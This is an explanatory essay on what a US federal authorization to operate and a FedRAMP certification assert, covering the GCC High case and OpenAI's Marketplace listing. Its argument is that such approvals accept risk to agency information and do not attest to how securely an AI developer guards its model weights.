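# What a Federal Authorization to Operate Asserts, and Why It Does Not Certify the Security of Model Weights

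## Federal information, cloud services and model weights

Before a U.S. federal agency uses an information system, a senior federal official must decide whether the risk is acceptable. The decision to go ahead is called an authorization to operate (ATO). Many of these systems are cloud services, which run on the seller's machines and which customers reach over the internet. For cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a security assessment that many agencies can reuse when making their own decisions. FedRAMP now uses the word "certification" for a service that has completed its process. Until 2026 the usual term was "FedRAMP authorization", which people confused with an agency's ATO, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

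Companies that develop AI models also sell cloud services. When a government lawyer asks a chat assistant to summarize a contract, the contract goes to servers run by the developer or its cloud supplier. The service is therefore subject to the same federal rules as payroll software or e-mail. Once the service is authorized, the seller can announce it, and readers may take the announcement as a sign that everything the company guards is secure, including its models. Whether that inference is justified depends on what the rules are meant to protect.

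### What agencies must protect

The rules exist to protect federal information and the systems that handle it. Circular A-130, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in July 2016, defines federal information as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates, collects, processes, maintains, disseminates, discloses or disposes of, in any medium or form. The definition covers a paper tax return, a recording of a call to a veterans' helpline, and a record on a contractor's hard drive if the contractor holds it for the government. Congress later adopted this definition for FedRAMP. The statutory text that FedRAMP reproduces gives "Federal information" the meaning it has in the circular or its successor.

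The duty to protect this information comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to provide protection in proportion to the harm that could result if someone read, used, disclosed, changed, disrupted or destroyed the information without permission. The duty covers information that the agency, or anyone on its behalf, collects or maintains, and systems that a contractor or another organization runs on the agency's behalf.

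If the law did not cover contractors' systems, agencies could avoid it by outsourcing. People give the government information about their incomes and illnesses, often because they have no choice, and a leak hurts them just as much when the server belongs to a vendor. The White House circular requires agencies to provide adequate security for federal information in contractors' systems, and it holds agency heads accountable for doing so. The U.S. Code requires agencies to test their safeguards at least once a year and to undergo a separate annual evaluation, performed by the agency's inspector general if it has one. Once an agency has reasonable grounds to conclude that a major incident has occurred, it has seven days to notify the responsible committees of Congress.

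Congress requires agencies to reduce security risk to an acceptable level, and to do so cost-effectively. The protection needed depends on how much harm a failure would do and to whom, so an agency may reasonably spend far more on guarding witness addresses than on guarding a published bus timetable.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* divides information security into three properties. Confidentiality means preserving authorized limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper alteration or destruction. Availability means that people who need the information can get it reliably and on time.

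An office that pays disability benefits holds medical reports, bank account numbers and a schedule of monthly payments. If a stranger downloads the medical reports, the office has lost confidentiality, even though every report is still in place and every payment still goes out. If someone changes the account number on a claim so that the money goes to a thief, the records have lost integrity, even if no secret has leaked. If the system is down on the day payments are due, availability has failed, and claimants can't pay their rent even if the records are still secret and accurate.

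An office can protect one security property well and another badly. It might keep excellent backups, which help with availability and repairing damage, but store each one on a server that half the staff can read. The extra copies then weaken confidentiality. Anyone told that a system is "secure" should ask which property is meant and whose information is protected.

### Who does what

Congress sets the duties through FISMA, passed in 2014, and the FedRAMP Authorization Act, passed at the end of 2022. The 2022 act gave FedRAMP a basis in statute.

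OMB, the president's budget office, turns the statutes into policy for agencies. Its director oversees their security practices and, under the U.S. Code, reports to Congress by March 1 each year on how well those practices work. The Secretary of Homeland Security administers the policies and can issue binding directives. Most of these powers do not cover national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of military forces, which have their own standards.

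The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the technical standards that agencies use to rate a system by the harm its failure could cause and to choose safeguards based on that rating. The agency that wants to use a system rates it, selects the safeguards, arranges for someone to assess them and monitors the system afterwards. The agency's authorizing official, a senior federal official who is accountable for the outcome, decides whether the system may run.

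The cloud provider builds and operates the service and supplies most of the evidence about it. An assessor, usually an outside firm that the provider hires, checks that evidence. The U.S. Code's *Independent assessment* section allows FedRAMP to use such firms to analyze and validate providers' security materials and attest to their quality. When FedRAMP itself decides the final result of an assessment, it now expects assessors to verify and validate what the provider does in practice, and they no longer make an overall recommendation for or against certification.

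FedRAMP reviews providers' cloud services for federal agencies. Young (2024) laid out its present structure in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a memorandum she issued as OMB's director. A program office in the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the government's buying and property, runs the reviews. A board of up to seven federal officials and experts sets requirements but does not normally vote on individual services. Young's stated aim was to protect federal information and systems even where the agency that owns them lacks complete control over them, so the program covers cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf. The detailed rules change often. The current set took effect in July 2026, and, judging by FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the program intends to revise them every year.

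These bodies all help protect the government's information and work, but none is responsible for protecting an AI company's model weights for the sake of the company or of people outside government whom a theft might endanger. The provider may protect the weights anyway, and some of the safeguards it installs for federal customers may help.

### What model weights are, and why theft matters

That property is the model's weights. A language model turns one piece of text into another through a vast amount of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random. During training, a program shows the model a large quantity of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned,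 such as grammar, chemistry and how to write software. Training a leading model takes scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and a staff of specialists, and the resulting weights are stored as a set of files.

The files that hold a model's weights are easy to copy. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive sold in shops. To run the model, a thief also needs its design, which describes how the weights fit together, software that carries out the arithmetic, and computers with enough memory. The design is short and often sits in the same folder as the weights. Free software already runs many models of similar design, and the computers are expensive but can be rented. The thief needs nothing else from the developer and can use the model without having paid to make it.

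A thief with a stolen password can use the model only through the developer's service, where the developer can log requests, block dangerous ones and close the account if it notices something odd. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't log or filter requests or shut the model off. The thief can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training can remove much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. No one can recall the stolen copy. It loses value as better models appear, but that may take a while, and an older model can still do harm if it can help with serious computer intrusions or weapons design.

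A theft of model weights is usually a loss of confidentiality only. The original files stay in place, unaltered, and the service keeps answering questions, so an agency that uses it might notice no change. The agency's own documents could be entirely safe when the weights leak. Conversely, a fault in the web page where staff type their questions might expose every agency document without exposing the weights.

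Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes weight security irrelevant for those models. When a developer keeps its weights closed, outsiders have good reason to want evidence that they are well guarded. A government may worry about a hostile state acquiring the model. Investors have money in an asset that could be stolen in a single intrusion. People with no stake in the company may also be harmed if criminals obtain a capable model and run it with no operator monitoring its use.

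Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's defenses themselves. The developer can describe them, but too much detail would help an attacker, and a company with weak defenses could easily give a general assurance. Outsiders therefore look for a check by someone else. A federal authorization appeals to them because it comes from a government, involves an assessor, and refers to security throughout its documents.

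### Whose information is it?

An AI service holds information that belongs to different parties. The contract that the government lawyer uploads and the question she types belong to the agency. FedRAMP (2026) calls such material "federal customer data", which it defines as the electronic material that an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to a cloud service. The term refers only to data that agency customers own. It excludes account details, usage statistics and similar records that the provider generates, although an agency can negotiate for more in its contract.

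The developer normally owns the weights. It made them before the lawyer typed anything, in most cases for its whole market, and it licenses or sells their use while keeping the files. The lawyer did not supply the weights, so they are not federal customer data. They do not appear to be federal information either, since the developer did not create them for the government. At least one department explicitly draws a line based on ownership. *Federal Information*, a Department of Energy definition, excludes information that a contract defines as the contractor's own. The department wrote it with contractors' records in general in mind, not AI, so it applies to weights only by analogy.

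Some cases are harder to classify. A summary that the model writes for the lawyer seems to be information created for the government, and therefore federal information, even though she did not supply it. Under FedRAMP's narrower term, it counts most clearly once she saves it in the service. If an agency pays a developer to train a model on the agency's case files, under a contract that gives the agency the result, those weights could well be federal information. FISMA also protects systems, and the servers that run the model for an agency have to hold a working copy of the weights, whoever owns them.

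Still, the agency usually owns the information it puts into an AI service, the developer owns the model, and the law behind federal authorization was written with the agency's information in mind. What can a reader learn about the security of the model's weights from the service's federal authorization?

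## The authorization to operate as an official's acceptance of risk

NIST, taking its wording from a 2016 White House circular, defines an authorization to operate (ATO) as "the official management decision given by a senior Federal official or officials". Like other management decisions, it is usually made with incomplete information. The authorizing official makes the decision and, according to NIST's glossary entry for *authorizing official*, has the authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk.

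Nobody else can take on that responsibility. In an FAQ, NIST (2021) rules out the system's owner, who has an interest in seeing it authorized. A deputy may read the documents and run the meetings but may not accept the risk. The plural "officials" in the definition allows joint authorization, in which several officials, sometimes from different agencies, share responsibility for one system.

The decision is "to authorize operation of an information system and to explicitly accept the risk". An information system is a particular set of computers, software, data and procedures organized for some task, not a company. A vendor with forty products may have one inside an authorized system and thirty-nine that no federal official has ever looked at. The word "explicitly" requires the official to accept the risk openly, so that if something goes wrong, it is clear who made the choice.

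The definition then lists whose losses count. The list begins with "agency operations (including mission, functions, image, or reputation)", so an official should consider embarrassment as well as stolen records. It continues with "agency assets, individuals, other organizations, and the Nation". These terms are broad, and it is debatable whether the last ones cover the theft of a vendor's model.

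Finally, under the definition, which never uses the word "secure", the official accepts the risk "based on the implementation of an agreed-upon set of security and privacy controls". NIST calls any safeguard a control, from a password rule to a locked door. The agency chooses the set for each system, so two authorized systems may have quite different safeguards. Authorization also applies to "common controls", which are safeguards that several systems share, such as the guards at a data center.

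### From categorization to monitoring

The White House circular requires agencies to make this decision by following the process in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). An agency first prepares by assigning roles and deciding how much risk it will tolerate. It then categorizes, or rates, the system, selects controls, usually by adjusting the standard set for that rating, and puts them in place. An assessor checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and achieves its purpose. The authorizing official decides only after this assessment, and the agency then monitors the system for as long as it runs.

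Well before that decision, the official sets the system's boundaries under the framework, and the official or a deputy approves its rating and the plan for its controls. These choices largely determine what the assessor tests and therefore what the evidence covers.

In the decision step, the system's owner assembles and submits the documents. The official, with help from the agency's security and privacy chiefs, determines how much risk the system poses and chooses a response to each risk, usually to fix the weakness or accept it. If the agency fixes it, an assessor tests the control again and adds the new result to the report without changing the old one. If the official accepts the weakness, it stays in the report and the agency watches for changes that would make it worse. NIST tells officials to recognize that "regardless of the risk response, there remains a degree of residual risk".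 The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports the decision to others in the agency.

Monitoring matters because the assessor's evidence goes out of date. Staff install new software, the agency finds new uses for the system, and attackers discover flaws that were unknown at the time of the assessment. NIST warns that changes made by outside providers can be hard to detect. This warning is quite relevant to AI services, whose developers often replace models. An agency with a good monitoring program may drop the expiry date from an ATO and have the official review the risk at set intervals instead. Events such as a new threat, a change in the supply chain, or a new authorizing official should prompt an earlier review.

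### What the official reads

The bundle of documents that goes to the official is the authorization package. Besides a summary, it has three main parts.

The security plan describes the system's requirements and the controls meant to satisfy them. It covers controls "in place or planned", so a control's appearance in the plan does not show that anyone has installed it. The assessment report gives the assessor's results, including the controls that fell short, and may recommend fixes. The plan of action and milestones lists the known weaknesses and how the agency intends to deal with them. It should also reflect the reasons for accepting particular deficiencies. NIST advises agencies with more vulnerabilities than they can realistically handle to rank them and address the worst first.

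The authorization process has a standard form for unrepaired weaknesses, so officials are plainly expected to approve some systems that have them. An official can properly grant an ATO to a system with a long list of known faults, provided that the official has read the list, understood it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. NIST calls it "paramount" to balance security and privacy against what the agency needs to get done. For example, a flood-warning system with a weak login page may be worth running while technicians repair the page, because without the system there would be no flood warnings.

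Outsiders rarely see the authorization package. NIST has agencies mark and protect its contents, since a list of open weaknesses would help an attacker. The public may therefore learn that an official authorized a system without learning what risks the official accepted.

### Which decisions an official can make

Under NIST's 2018 framework, an authorizing official can make four types of decision. The first is the ATO, which carries terms and conditions and normally an end date. The official may limit the number of users, restrict the hours of operation, require extra logging or switch off some functions. The official may also authorize a system briefly so that staff can test it in real conditions before every control is ready. NIST no longer recognizes an "interim" ATO as a separate category, so a short, heavily restricted authorization and a broad one are both called ATOs.

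A common control authorization covers shared safeguards. If one office runs a building that houses ten systems, an official can accept the risk of the building's guards, locks and fire protection once, and the system owners can then rely on those safeguards. An ATO for any of the ten systems therefore depends partly on another official's acceptance of risk.

An authorization to use lets one agency build on another's work. Suppose one department has authorized a shared travel-booking system and a second wants to use it. The second department's official reads the existing package and considers how old the results are and whether the system will hold more sensitive information than before. The official may ask for further safeguards before accepting the risk on the second department's behalf. Both officials must sign because they accept different risks. According to NIST, the first accepts the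 risk of the system that a federal body provides, and the second accepts the risk of using it with the customer's information.

The fourth decision is denial, which the official issues when the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it quickly enough. If the system is already running, the agency must stop it. An official can also rescind an earlier approval, for example because the owner has broken its conditions. According to NIST, failure to receive an authorization means that the controls have significant deficiencies. But NIST does not treat approval as a guarantee that they have none, and an official may knowingly approve a system with significant deficiencies.

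### A finding, a certification and a decision

Much of the confusion about federal authorizations comes from running together three acts that different people perform.

| | Assessor | Certifier | Authorizing official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical statement | "This safeguard works." | "This service completed our process." | "I accept what remains." |
| Subject | A control, as the assessor tested it | The steps a provider went through | The risk to those the official must consider |
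| How it can go wrong | The safeguard did not in fact work | Someone skipped a step | The official misjudged the risk or the need |

An assessor's finding is true or false, and someone else can check it by repeating the test. A certifier's statement is also true or false, but it is about whether a service completed a process, which the service can do with poor results in some areas if the process allows them. FedRAMP's certification is a statement of this kind, and agencies may use it as evidence.

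The official's decision is different because it settles what the agency will do. It may be wise or rash, and within the official's powers or outside them. Because the decision rests on an estimate of the risk, an outsider can infer that a responsible person read the package and thought the system worth running. But the outsider cannot easily infer the estimate itself, since an approval based on strong safeguards looks the same as one based on pressing need.

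Two officials can read the same assessment and properly reach different decisions. In its 2021 answers, NIST mentions multiplying harm by likelihood as one way to quantify a risk. Suppose an assessor finds a flaw in a writing tool and estimates a 2 percent chance each year that an intruder will use it to read everything in the tool. One official wants the tool for press releases. A leak would cost perhaps $50,000 in cleanup and embarrassment, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year, and the official approves. Another wants it for letters to protected witnesses, where a leak might do harm that the agency values at $100 million. The expected loss is then $2 million a year, and the official refuses. Real decisions seldom come with such exact figures, and NIST adds that priorities also depend on available resources and on how much risk the organization will tolerate.

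Officials can disagree even about the same system in the same agency. NIST has a new authorizing official review the current decision and the package behind it. If the new official finds the risk acceptable, they sign a new decision and take over responsibility. If not, they can impose new conditions or start the authorization again. Nothing in this procedure implies that the predecessor made a mistake. NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010), which the 2018 framework replaced, likewise said that agencies following the same guidance could arrive at different but equally acceptable security solutions.

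### "Certification and accreditation"

Before 2010, the usual federal name for the process was "certification and accreditation", or C&A. Certification was the technical examination of the safeguards, and accreditation was the manager's decision that followed. These terms already separated the finding from the decision, although neither word makes that obvious to a newcomer.

The decision itself has hardly changed. According to one older definition in NIST's glossary, "by accrediting a system or application, a manager accepts the associated risk". Another, from a federal standard on minimum security, matches the present definition of an ATO almost word for word. The main difference is that the older text covers only risk to the agency and individuals, while the present one adds risk to other organizations and the nation.

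NIST dropped C&A because of how the process worked in practice. In its 2010 guide, NIST sought to turn what it called a "static, procedural activity" into a more dynamic one, with continual monitoring and a steady supply of information to the officials who accept risk. Evidence that is accurate on the day an official signs can be badly out of date a year later. The guide's stated reasons concern this problem, not the possibility that the public might misread the word "certification". That word has since returned in a new sense, as FedRAMP's 2026 name for the completion of its own process.

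### A letter for a drafting assistant

Suppose a small federal agency pays grants to farmers, and 300 of its staff answer letters from applicants. The agency wants them to use an AI assistant that drafts replies. The assistant is a cloud service with a FedRAMP certification.

Following FedRAMP's guide for agencies, *Initial Agency Authorization*, the staff first write down which letters the assistant will help with, who will use it and what information it will handle. They consult the provider's package for evidence about the provider's work, then test their own part, including the logins, the settings and the flow of activity records to the agency's monitoring team. The guide specifies that the resulting ATO applies to the agency's system and its use of the cloud service.

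Two weaknesses are still open when the package reaches the authorizing official. The provider can take 45 days to repair serious flaws in the component that reads uploaded documents, and the agency wanted 30. On the agency's side, activity records reach the monitoring team a day late, so an intruder who stole an employee's password could work unobserved for that long. The provider promises faster repairs by spring, and the agency's technicians need six months to fix the delay. The official thinks that quicker answers for farmers are worth the risk in the meantime, and signs this letter:

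> I authorize the Correspondence System, including its use of the drafting assistant, to operate until September 30, 2027. I have read the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action and milestones. Two weaknesses remain open. The provider is slow to repair its document reader, and our activity records are delayed by one day. I accept the remaining risk to the agency, the people who write to us, other organizations and the Nation, on three conditions. Staff may not enter bank details or medical information. The link between the assistant and our shared drives must stay off. The system owner must report to me every month on both weaknesses. I will review this decision if the provider suffers a breach or makes a major change to the service.

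The letter contains the elements that NIST asks for: a decision, its terms, an end date and the events that would reopen it. In it, the official states that she has read certain documents, knows of two weaknesses, and permits a particular use for a limited time. She also implies that she judges the remaining risk acceptable. If an intruder gets in through the document reader forty days after someone discovers a flaw there, the letter does not become false, because the official accepted that risk. Her superiors may still ask whether she should have accepted it.

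The official doesn't claim in the letter that the system has only two weaknesses, since an assessor can report only what the assessment found. She doesn't promise that the drafts will be accurate or that the assistant would be a safe place for bank details, which she has forbidden. She also doesn't say whether another agency should use the service, or how the provider guards its master copies of the model's weights. She might have considered how the weights are guarded, but nothing in the letter indicates that she did.

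The official can also withdraw her permission for reasons unrelated to the provider. If a supervisor switches on the link to the shared drives, the agency has broken a condition of the ATO and she may rescind it, even though the provider's defenses have not changed. The ATO therefore does not measure a property of the provider.

The provider may announce that a federal agency has authorized its assistant. That would be roughly true, but the announcement is unlikely to mention the end date, the three conditions or the slow repairs.

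### Approval despite doubts: GCC High

In that example, the official could name the weaknesses and judge how much they mattered. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of office services for sensitive government work, is a harder case. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reconstructed its history in 2026 from internal memos, e-mails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

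The Justice Department evaluated Microsoft's GCC High, judged it acceptable and authorized it in early 2020. The authorization was the department's own decision to accept risk. FedRAMP began a separate review that April. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers, and said they never received enough detail. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the effort and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

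A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team got through two of the many services in GCC High, found problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it repaired them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. The team justified this in its summary by saying that refusal would affect the agencies that already used GCC High.

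Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, had met FedRAMP's conditions and had never received the reviewers' harshest feedback. Kratos, one of the firms that assessed the product for Microsoft, stands by its favorable assessment. Parts of the story rely on anonymous sources, but its central point comes from FedRAMP's own records, and Microsoft acknowledges the years of argument. The records show that FedRAMP approved GCC High even though its reviewers had serious written doubts. The reviewers' complaint was that they could not tell whether the product was secure, so the records do not establish that it was insecure.

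NIST's process has an official determine a risk before accepting it, but one reviewer told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns." Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater". However, pulling a widely used service out of several agencies is costly and carries risks too, and the Justice Department regarded the cloud as an improvement on its old data centers. An official who balances security against an agency's work, as NIST advises, could reasonably give weight to both points. If so, the approval partly reflects how hard the product had become to remove, which is not evidence of how well it protects anything.

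The 2024 approval was then called a FedRAMP authorization, and it did not accept risk on any agency's behalf. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the program's job is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves whether a service is safe enough to use, not to make that judgment for them. In this case, the information included a frank warning to agencies. The wider public learned of the reviewers' reservations more than a year later, from a news report.

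## The FedRAMP certification as reusable evidence for agencies

FedRAMP, which dates from 2011, exists to reduce duplicate security assessments, so it gives agencies shared evidence and leaves an official at each one to decide whether to accept the risk. If thirty agencies want the same payroll service and each follows NIST's process alone, the provider answers thirty sets of questions about the same passwords and data centers, and thirty assessors write much the same report. Under FedRAMP, the agencies can share one report. According to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, one interested agency typically helped a provider through the review, and other agencies could then take up the service.

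### What the law certifies

A FedRAMP authorization is by definition a certification, whereas in an agency's authorization to operate (ATO) an official accepts a risk and certifies nothing. The FedRAMP Authorization Act, in the text given in Civic Source's *44 U.S.C. § 3607*, defines a FedRAMP authorization as "a certification that a cloud computing product or service has" either completed a FedRAMP authorization process or received a provisional authorization to operate, an older approval that a joint board used to issue. The same list of definitions takes the meaning of "authorization to operate" from the White House circular, so Congress used the word "authorization" for two quite different acts.

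According to the statute's wording, FedRAMP certifies that a service has completed a process. That process produces an authorization package, which the statute defines as the essential information that an agency can use to decide whether to authorize a system. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP described its older kind of review similarly, saying that reviewers check that the package is complete and that an agency could base a decision on it.

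Young's 2024 memorandum on the program, which FedRAMP reproduces on its site, goes somewhat further. Young wrote that a FedRAMP authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service" but does establish that the service's security is "presumptively adequate for use by Federal agencies". When FedRAMP's director signs without a sponsoring agency, the signature also indicates that the service met FedRAMP's requirements. These are claims about the service as well as its paperwork, so a reader may fairly conclude that a certified service has met some standard. It is harder to know how demanding that standard is in practice, because FedRAMP approved GCC High when its own reviewers could not tell how secure it was.

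### The presumption of adequacy

Under the Act, once a service holds a FedRAMP authorization at a given level, an agency must presume that the assessment in the package is adequate for its own ATO at that level or below. The agency can't make the provider repeat the assessment merely because it prefers its own assessor. Young's memorandum extends the presumption to services built on other services. For example, if a drafting assistant runs on another company's certified servers, reviewers of the assistant should presume that the assessment of those servers is adequate.

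The agency must presume that the assessment is adequate, but its official may still decline to accept the risk. Young's memorandum leaves agency heads with all their duties under FISMA, including the duty to determine what security they need.

An agency can also overcome the presumption on either of two grounds. The first is a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package reflects, for example because a particular law governs the agency's records. The second is that the information in the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" for making the decision. If the agency does further work and issues a new authorization, it must record why it found the earlier package deficient and inform FedRAMP. The FedRAMP director then decides whether the program should use its own resources on a revised package. The presumption lasts only while the provider meets its continuing obligations.

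ATOs from twenty agencies may all rest on one assessment. If the assessor missed a flaw, the twenty officials who issued the ATOs probably missed it too, so for people outside government, a long list of federal customers is better evidence of demand than of scrutiny. The presumption adds no evidence of its own. It is a rule for dividing work among agencies, and it does not bind investors or foreign governments.

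### Certification and classes

Both providers and federal officials misunderstood the word "authorization." FedRAMP reported in its January proposal that providers often thought the label let any agency use their service immediately, and that federal employees often thought they could use a listed service without asking their own agency. Some security officials believed that FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing the service for them, and sometimes did not read the package. When FedRAMP explained its new terms, it wrote that far too many people inside and outside government had mistaken its authorization for a "blanket risk acceptance" across the federal government.

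On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP changed the labels on its Marketplace, the public catalog of services that have completed or begun the FedRAMP process. On June 24 it released the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which made "certification" the general term and replaced Low, Moderate and High with four certification classes. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Class B was formerly Low, Class C Moderate and Class D High, while Class A is a new entry class for providers that plan to move up. Existing certifications come under the new rules from January 1, 2027.

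FedRAMP had borrowed the old levels from a federal scheme for rating an agency's own systems, which only the agency can rate. The same chat service might be part of a low-rated system in one office and a high-rated one in another, and FedRAMP encourages agencies to reuse its materials in both. In a July post, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that the new classes instead let providers scale their investment and their "level of assurance", roughly how much reason for confidence they supply. In its January proposal, which had six numbered levels rather than the eventual four classes, FedRAMP warned more bluntly that the levels "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall!" They indicated only the coverage and depth of the assessment materials.

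A class mostly tells an agency how much evidence and reporting to expect, and two services in the same class may differ a good deal in how hard they are to break into. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless describes the classes as the level of security that the service is to provide. That reading is understandable, because a higher class brings heavier duties. By the firm's account, a Class D provider has 15 minutes to make its first report of a serious incident, while a Class A or B provider has a business day to report a minor one.

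FedRAMP also changed what providers put in the package. A record of security decisions replaces the security plan, because FedRAMP considers a provider's plans less relevant than the outcomes of its decisions. A list of accepted weaknesses replaces the plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP observed that providers mostly used that plan to tolerate weaknesses for a long time.

The new term "certified" may well clear up the confusion among agency staff, but to someone comparing AI companies' websites, it probably sounds more like a guarantee than "authorized" did.

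### Types and paths

Each certification also has a type and a path, and both affect what the label means. The older type, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of controls. FedRAMP's proposal described a Rev5 review as an assessment at one point in time, based mainly on filed paperwork. FedRAMP announced the newer type, 20x, in March 2025. Under 20x, the provider supplies measurements called Key Security Indicators and automates much of the checking, so that agencies can see the current state of the service. An indicator might track the share of staff accounts that require a second proof of identity at login.

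A Rev5 certification thus means roughly that the file was sufficient when FedRAMP reviewed it, while a 20x certification means that the provider can keep demonstrating the state of its service. The 20x certification is more useful if the indicators measure the right things. The provider still supplies the measurements, although an assessor examines them. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027.

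On the agency path, an agency's authorizing official signs after finding the service acceptable for that agency's use, and FedRAMP's director is responsible for ensuring that the result can support the presumption of adequacy. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that the AI company xAI is taking this path for its model Grok, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor. On the program path, the director signs, and no agency needs to have accepted any risk. A program certification alone is therefore not evidence that an official has assessed the service for an actual use.

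### OpenAI's Marketplace listing

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a service in the FedRAMP Marketplace. In late November 2026, the main lines of its listing were as follows.

| Line | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Service | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | What FedRAMP certified |
| Status | FedRAMP Certified, as of January 9, 2026 | The service has completed the process |
| Phase | Ongoing Certification | The provider must keep monitoring and reporting |
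| Type | 20x Pilot | A trial version of the newer assessment |
| Path | Program | FedRAMP's director signed |
| Class | Class C (Moderate) | Documentation and reporting at the former Moderate level |
| Authorizations | 1 | Letters permitting an agency to operate or use the service |

FedRAMP certified a service here, not the company or any particular model. Federal customers get separate versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, which lets customers' own software send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the federal versions lack some commercial features and that API requests must go through a designated address.

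OpenAI can also change the models inside the service. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), the GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers under the existing certification one day after their public release in July 2026. The 2026 rules require providers to notify agencies before making changes that bring substantial new risks, but routine recurring changes need no notice. OpenAI announced its Moderate certification in April, so FedRAMP's review almost certainly did not cover the models that agencies were using by August.

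The certification class also applies to the hosted service. In a table on its government page, OpenAI claims only Low and Moderate for the services it runs itself, but High for versions that run in Amazon's cloud for government customers. The same developer's models can therefore be offered under different certifications, depending on who hosts them.

OpenAI received a pilot certification, but the Marketplace did not display the word "Pilot" until October 21, 2026. FedRAMP opened applications for full 20x certification in Classes B and C only on August 31, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026), months after OpenAI's approval. OpenAI still held a pilot certification in early November, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, had just become the first company to obtain a full Class C certification.

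The two labels are not equivalent. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that FedRAMP gave 26 companies pilot certifications while it was still writing the final requirements, which demand more assurance than the pilot did. FedRAMP noted in its review of the Moderate pilot that assessors had been unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. That is a reason for caution about every certification from that pilot, including OpenAI's, although it doesn't show that any particular assessor tested too little.

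OpenAI (2026) announced its "FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization" on April 27, more than three months after the date on the listing that the announcement links to. The listing's January date cannot be the date of the Moderate certification, because FedRAMP granted the first 20x certifications at that level on March 6.

The most likely explanation is that the service received an earlier certification at the Low level on January 9, and that FedRAMP later raised the class on OpenAI's listing but apparently left the first date in place. In September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) put ChatGPT Enterprise on a priority list, with a plan to complete 20x Low by early November. The federal government then shut down from October 1 to November 13. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP could not meet with providers during the shutdown, and its staff carried unfinished Low reviews over into the next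 phase. A Low certification in early January would fit that delay. It would also fit the design of the pilot, since FedRAMP promised priority for Moderate to services that completed the Low phase. Perplexity had a similar history. In the spring of 2026, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listed that service as certified on February 1 in Class B, the former Low.

This is an inference, and some of the evidence is against it. On February 19, Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) cited an unnamed person who said OpenAI's low-level pilot approval was still to come. The source's information may have been out of date, or FedRAMP may have dated the certification from an earlier step. FedRAMP also does not always keep the first date. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that the date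 on Perplexity's listing moved to October 28 when it obtained its full certification. Nextgov/FCW gives a third date, January 2025, for the first certification of a government version of ChatGPT. That is two months before FedRAMP announced 20x, so it can't refer to this type of certification and may be a mistake for January 2026.

A reader who combines the class and the date will conclude that OpenAI has held a Moderate certification since January 9, which is wrong by at least eight weeks.

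The single authorization is also hard to interpret, and the true number of agencies may well be higher than one. The Marketplace describes the figure as the total number of letters that permit operation or use, which suggests that one agency has accepted the risk. But several of the GPT-5.6 models were available to all staff of the Department of Health and Human Services by August, according to Nextgov/FCW's unnamed source. FedRAMP has also acknowledged that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use pilot services.

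It is also possible that the one letter did not come from an agency. In the spring, when Perplexity held only a pilot certification, its listing showed one authorization and no reuses. FedRAMP may count its own program approval as the first authorization, in which case a service on that path would start at one before any agency had authorized it. The Marketplace stopped showing reuse figures in July, so the public can no longer check the number there.

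The phase on the listing means that OpenAI must continue to meet FedRAMP's requirements to keep its certification. In July 2026 FedRAMP tested whether providers would answer a message sent to their security contacts. Providers of 652 services replied, and FedRAMP took steps toward revoking the certifications of the ten that failed. Under the 2026 rules, providers must also report every quarter on changes to the service, accepted vulnerabilities and any reported incidents.

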